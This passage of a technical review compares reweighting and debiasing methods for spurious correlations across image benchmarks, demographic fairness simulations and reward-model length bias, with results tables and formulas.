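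Most benchmarks have a conflict ratio of 5% or less. Lee and colleagues, three of whom had worked on feature swapping and BiasEnsemble, also tested those methods at 20%. The table gives accuracy on test data without the correlation. The face images come from BFFHQ.

| Dataset | Conflict ratio | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Feature swapping | BiasEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
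| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 34.6% | 62.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 81.6% | 86.4% | 84.1% | 88.7% |
| Colored MNIST | 20% | 92.8% | 90.8% | 92.0% | 91.3% |
| Faces | 0.5% | 73.5% | 73.1% | 71.7% | 69.6% |
| Faces | 5% | 89.4% | 78.6% | 85.1% | 79.8% |
| Faces | 20% | 95.5% | 83.6% | 91.0% | 89.6% |
| Waterbirds | 0.5% | 64.2% | 59.8% | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Waterbirds | 5% | 73.2% | 65.8% | 74.4% | 70.8% |
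| Waterbirds | 20% | 79.2% | 72.9% | 77.2% | 78.0% |

At a ratio of 20%, ordinary training outperforms all three methods on every dataset in the table, and on the face dataset it also does so at the lower ratios. The large gains on Colored MNIST at 0.5% therefore don't reliably predict how well these methods work on photographs or on milder shortcuts.

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, argue that real shortcuts are weaker than benchmark ones and also affect fewer examples. They measure the magnitude of a shortcut value $s$ by how far it shifts the distribution of labels:

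$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(y)\,\|\,P(y \mid s)\big)$$

Prevalence is the share of examples that have a shortcut value with a magnitude above some threshold. In the cow and camel data, the magnitude is 0.83 for both grass and sand, and the prevalence is 100% because every photograph has one or the other. If 90% of the photographs had a plain studio background, the magnitude for grass and sand would still be 0.83, but the prevalence would be 10%. At a threshold of 0.1, prevalence is 100% in the usual synthetic benchmarks, 8% for gender and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of web photographs, and 15% for race and risk level in COMPAS, a dataset of predictions about reoffending.

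Methods that rely on a biased model have trouble when the shortcut is rare. The studio photographs contain no shortcut, so the biased model must learn the animals' shapes from them. As its loss on them falls, Learning from Failure gives them low weights, even though they are the best examples for learning shape. On a version of Colored MNIST with strong but rare shortcuts, Learning from Failure scored 63.3%, compared with 89.8% for ordinary training. With no shortcut, it scored 70.2%, compared with 94.1% for ordinary training.

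Kuang and colleagues offer a simple fix for images. They cut the biased model's training images into patches and shuffle them, which destroys shape but leaves colour and texture. The fix raised Learning from Failure to 93.2% on the data without a shortcut, still slightly below ordinary training. Two real datasets can't show what real biases are like in general. But nobody knows in advance how strong an unlabelled shortcut is, so the risk of harm is a good reason to compare any label-free method with ordinary training.

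Benchmarks also disagree with each other. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that last-layer retraining (DFR) was the best of the compared methods on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different contexts. To describe how much of a dataset's difficulty comes from the shortcut, they train one model the ordinary way and one with inverse-frequency weights, then compare the probabilities these give to the correct labels in the worst group:

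$$K = \log\frac{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{ordinary model})}$$

$K$ is 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.15 for MNLI with negation as the shortcut. Bell and colleagues conclude that MNLI is not a valid test of shortcut removal, which fits the earlier evidence that equal group weights barely help there. Group DRO's large lead on MNLI is therefore weak evidence for choosing it when the shortcut is strong.

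They suggest calculating $K$ for a new dataset and using whichever method did best on the benchmark with the closest value. In their test on eight datasets, this rule gave the best or joint-best result on five, but on MetaShift it scored 72.3%, compared with 80.0% for resampling. Across all eight, their figures average 71.8% for the rule, 72.3% for always resampling and 71.5% for always using group DRO. Simple resampling is therefore at least as good a default as the rule. $K$ is still worth calculating, because a value near zero suggests that the worst group's problem is something other than the shortcut.

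### Two shortcuts at once

UrbanCars has two shortcuts, while most benchmarks have one. Each type of car usually appears with a particular background and a particular object beside it. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) uses UrbanCars to test methods for frozen models such as CLIP. These methods use a text description of the shortcut to find the corresponding direction in the model's features and remove that direction, rather than reweighting examples. The table gives accuracy on the worst group in which both shortcuts fail, with the same kind of linear classifier trained on each set of features.

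| Features | Language model names the shortcuts | Researchers name the true shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 3.23% | 17.74% |
| RoboShot | 8.06% | – |
| PRISM-mini | 11.29% | 20.97% |
| Unchanged CLIP features | 38.71% | 38.71% |

Every correction made the classifier worse. The figures are all multiples of 1/62, which suggests the group has only 62 test images, but the differences are too large to be due to chance. Part of the problem is that a language model can't predict a shortcut that exists only because of how someone built the dataset. But even with the correct shortcut names, the methods did worse than the plain classifier. Mertia and colleagues note that the directions for the two shortcuts overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.58, so removing one leaves part of the other. Removing both can also damage features that identify the car.

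The paper's own method finds pairs of images from different classes that the frozen model places unusually close together. On UrbanCars, 94.8% of these pairs share at least one shortcut, compared with 18.1% of all pairs from different classes. The method learns a linear map that pushes these close pairs apart while keeping each class together, and it reaches 81.2% without any description of the shortcuts.

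The experiment shows a risk of removing feature directions, but it is not direct evidence against reweighting. Anyone who reweights should still measure accuracy on every combination of the known shortcuts, because balancing the backgrounds may not balance the objects beside the cars.

### When the groups are demographic

Reweighting is also a common fairness method, where it can do harm that overall accuracy doesn't show. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) studied fairness across demographic groups. They used the same weights as Makar and colleagues, but with $s$ standing for group membership. They simulated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people for each of several conditions. In the condition where reweighting did the most harm, a minority group made up 20% of the people and had a true illness rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% in the majority.

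In the minority group, reweighting raised the share of ill people the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. The gap between the groups narrowed, but about three quarters of that narrowing came from worse results for the minority. The harm appeared with all six types of classifier tested, while overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

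The weights make illness equally common in both groups, so they pull each group's predicted risk towards the overall rate. For logistic regression, the shift in log-odds is

$$\log\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)} - \log\frac{P(y=1\mid s)}{P(y=0\mid s)}$$

The overall rate here is 10.7%, close to the majority's rate, so the minority's log-odds fall by 0.26 while the majority's rise by only about 0.08.

Unlike the background behind a bird, group membership still predicts illness in the test data. Removing a correlation helps if the correlation will fail in use, but does harm if it is real and will last. If doctors diagnose the minority less often, the recorded rates may be wrong, and reweighting could reduce or increase the error depending on its direction. The simulations assume accurate labels and a fixed decision threshold. Ionescu and colleagues recommend reporting error rates for each group, and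 suggest group-specific thresholds as an alternative when the aim is equal error rates.

### Reweighting for language models and reward models

Shortcuts don't always harm a fine-tuned language model. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with two preference-learning methods, using data in which either 10% or 90% of examples had a spurious correlation. Performance often, but not always, fell at the higher level, and no training method was best on every task. So it makes sense to measure the harm before adding a remedy. One option for reasoning tasks is the method in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), which computes a shortcut score $S$ from each example's gradients and weights the example by $\exp(-\lambda S)$.

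The most detailed recent test of reweighting used a reward model, which scores answers so that a language model can be trained to produce better ones. Reward models learn from pairs of answers in which people or other models have marked one as better. The better answer is often longer, so length becomes a shortcut. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on 74,508 such pairs and tested it on RM-Bench. In this benchmark, the correct answer is longer or more elaborately formatted than the wrong one in the Easy part, matches it in style in the Normal part, and is shorter or plainer in the Hard part.

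The researchers estimated how slightly increasing each training pair's weight would change the model's loss on each part. They then calculated weights intended to raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Normal and Hard, and retrained the model. About 5% of the weights were negative, so the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs. The weights are otherwise mild, with an effective sample size of roughly three quarters of the data.

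| Test | Ordinary training | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RM-Bench average | 66.9% | 66.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% |

Reweighting raised the score by 14.2 points on Hard, where the ordinary model did worse than guessing, and lowered it by 14.0 on Easy. The Normal score, which depends on content because style gives no clue there, fell slightly. The model relied less on style but was no better at judging content.

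The averages also hid a serious drop in accuracy, from 96.3% to 52.2%, on harmless requests in the Easy part that merely sound dangerous. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. The method had given these pairs an average weight of only 0.27 and had swapped the labels of 27% of them, which taught the model to favour refusals. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the drop from 44.1 to 13.3 points and kept the whole gain on Hard. A version with separate targets for each subject area avoided most of the problem but gained less on Hard (10.2 points) and lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2.

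Weights based on length alone did far worse. They overcorrected, leaving accuracy higher on Hard than on Easy, and reduced performance on RewardBench 2 much more. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites similar evidence from Bu and colleagues (2025), who found that balancing the data by length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled failures on prompts where people prefer a longer answer. It also warns that suppressing one bias can push a reward model towards another, such as favouring flattery or a confident tone. Because longer answers are sometimes better, the aim should not be to remove the influence of length completely.

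The main weakness of the reward-model experiment is that the researchers used RM-Bench both to determine the weights and to measure the result. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, but they consulted it when choosing their settings. Estimating the effect of every pair also took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. The same weights raised scores on Hard by 16.0 and 13.6 points for a smaller and a larger model from the same family, but by only 2.8 points for a model from a different family.
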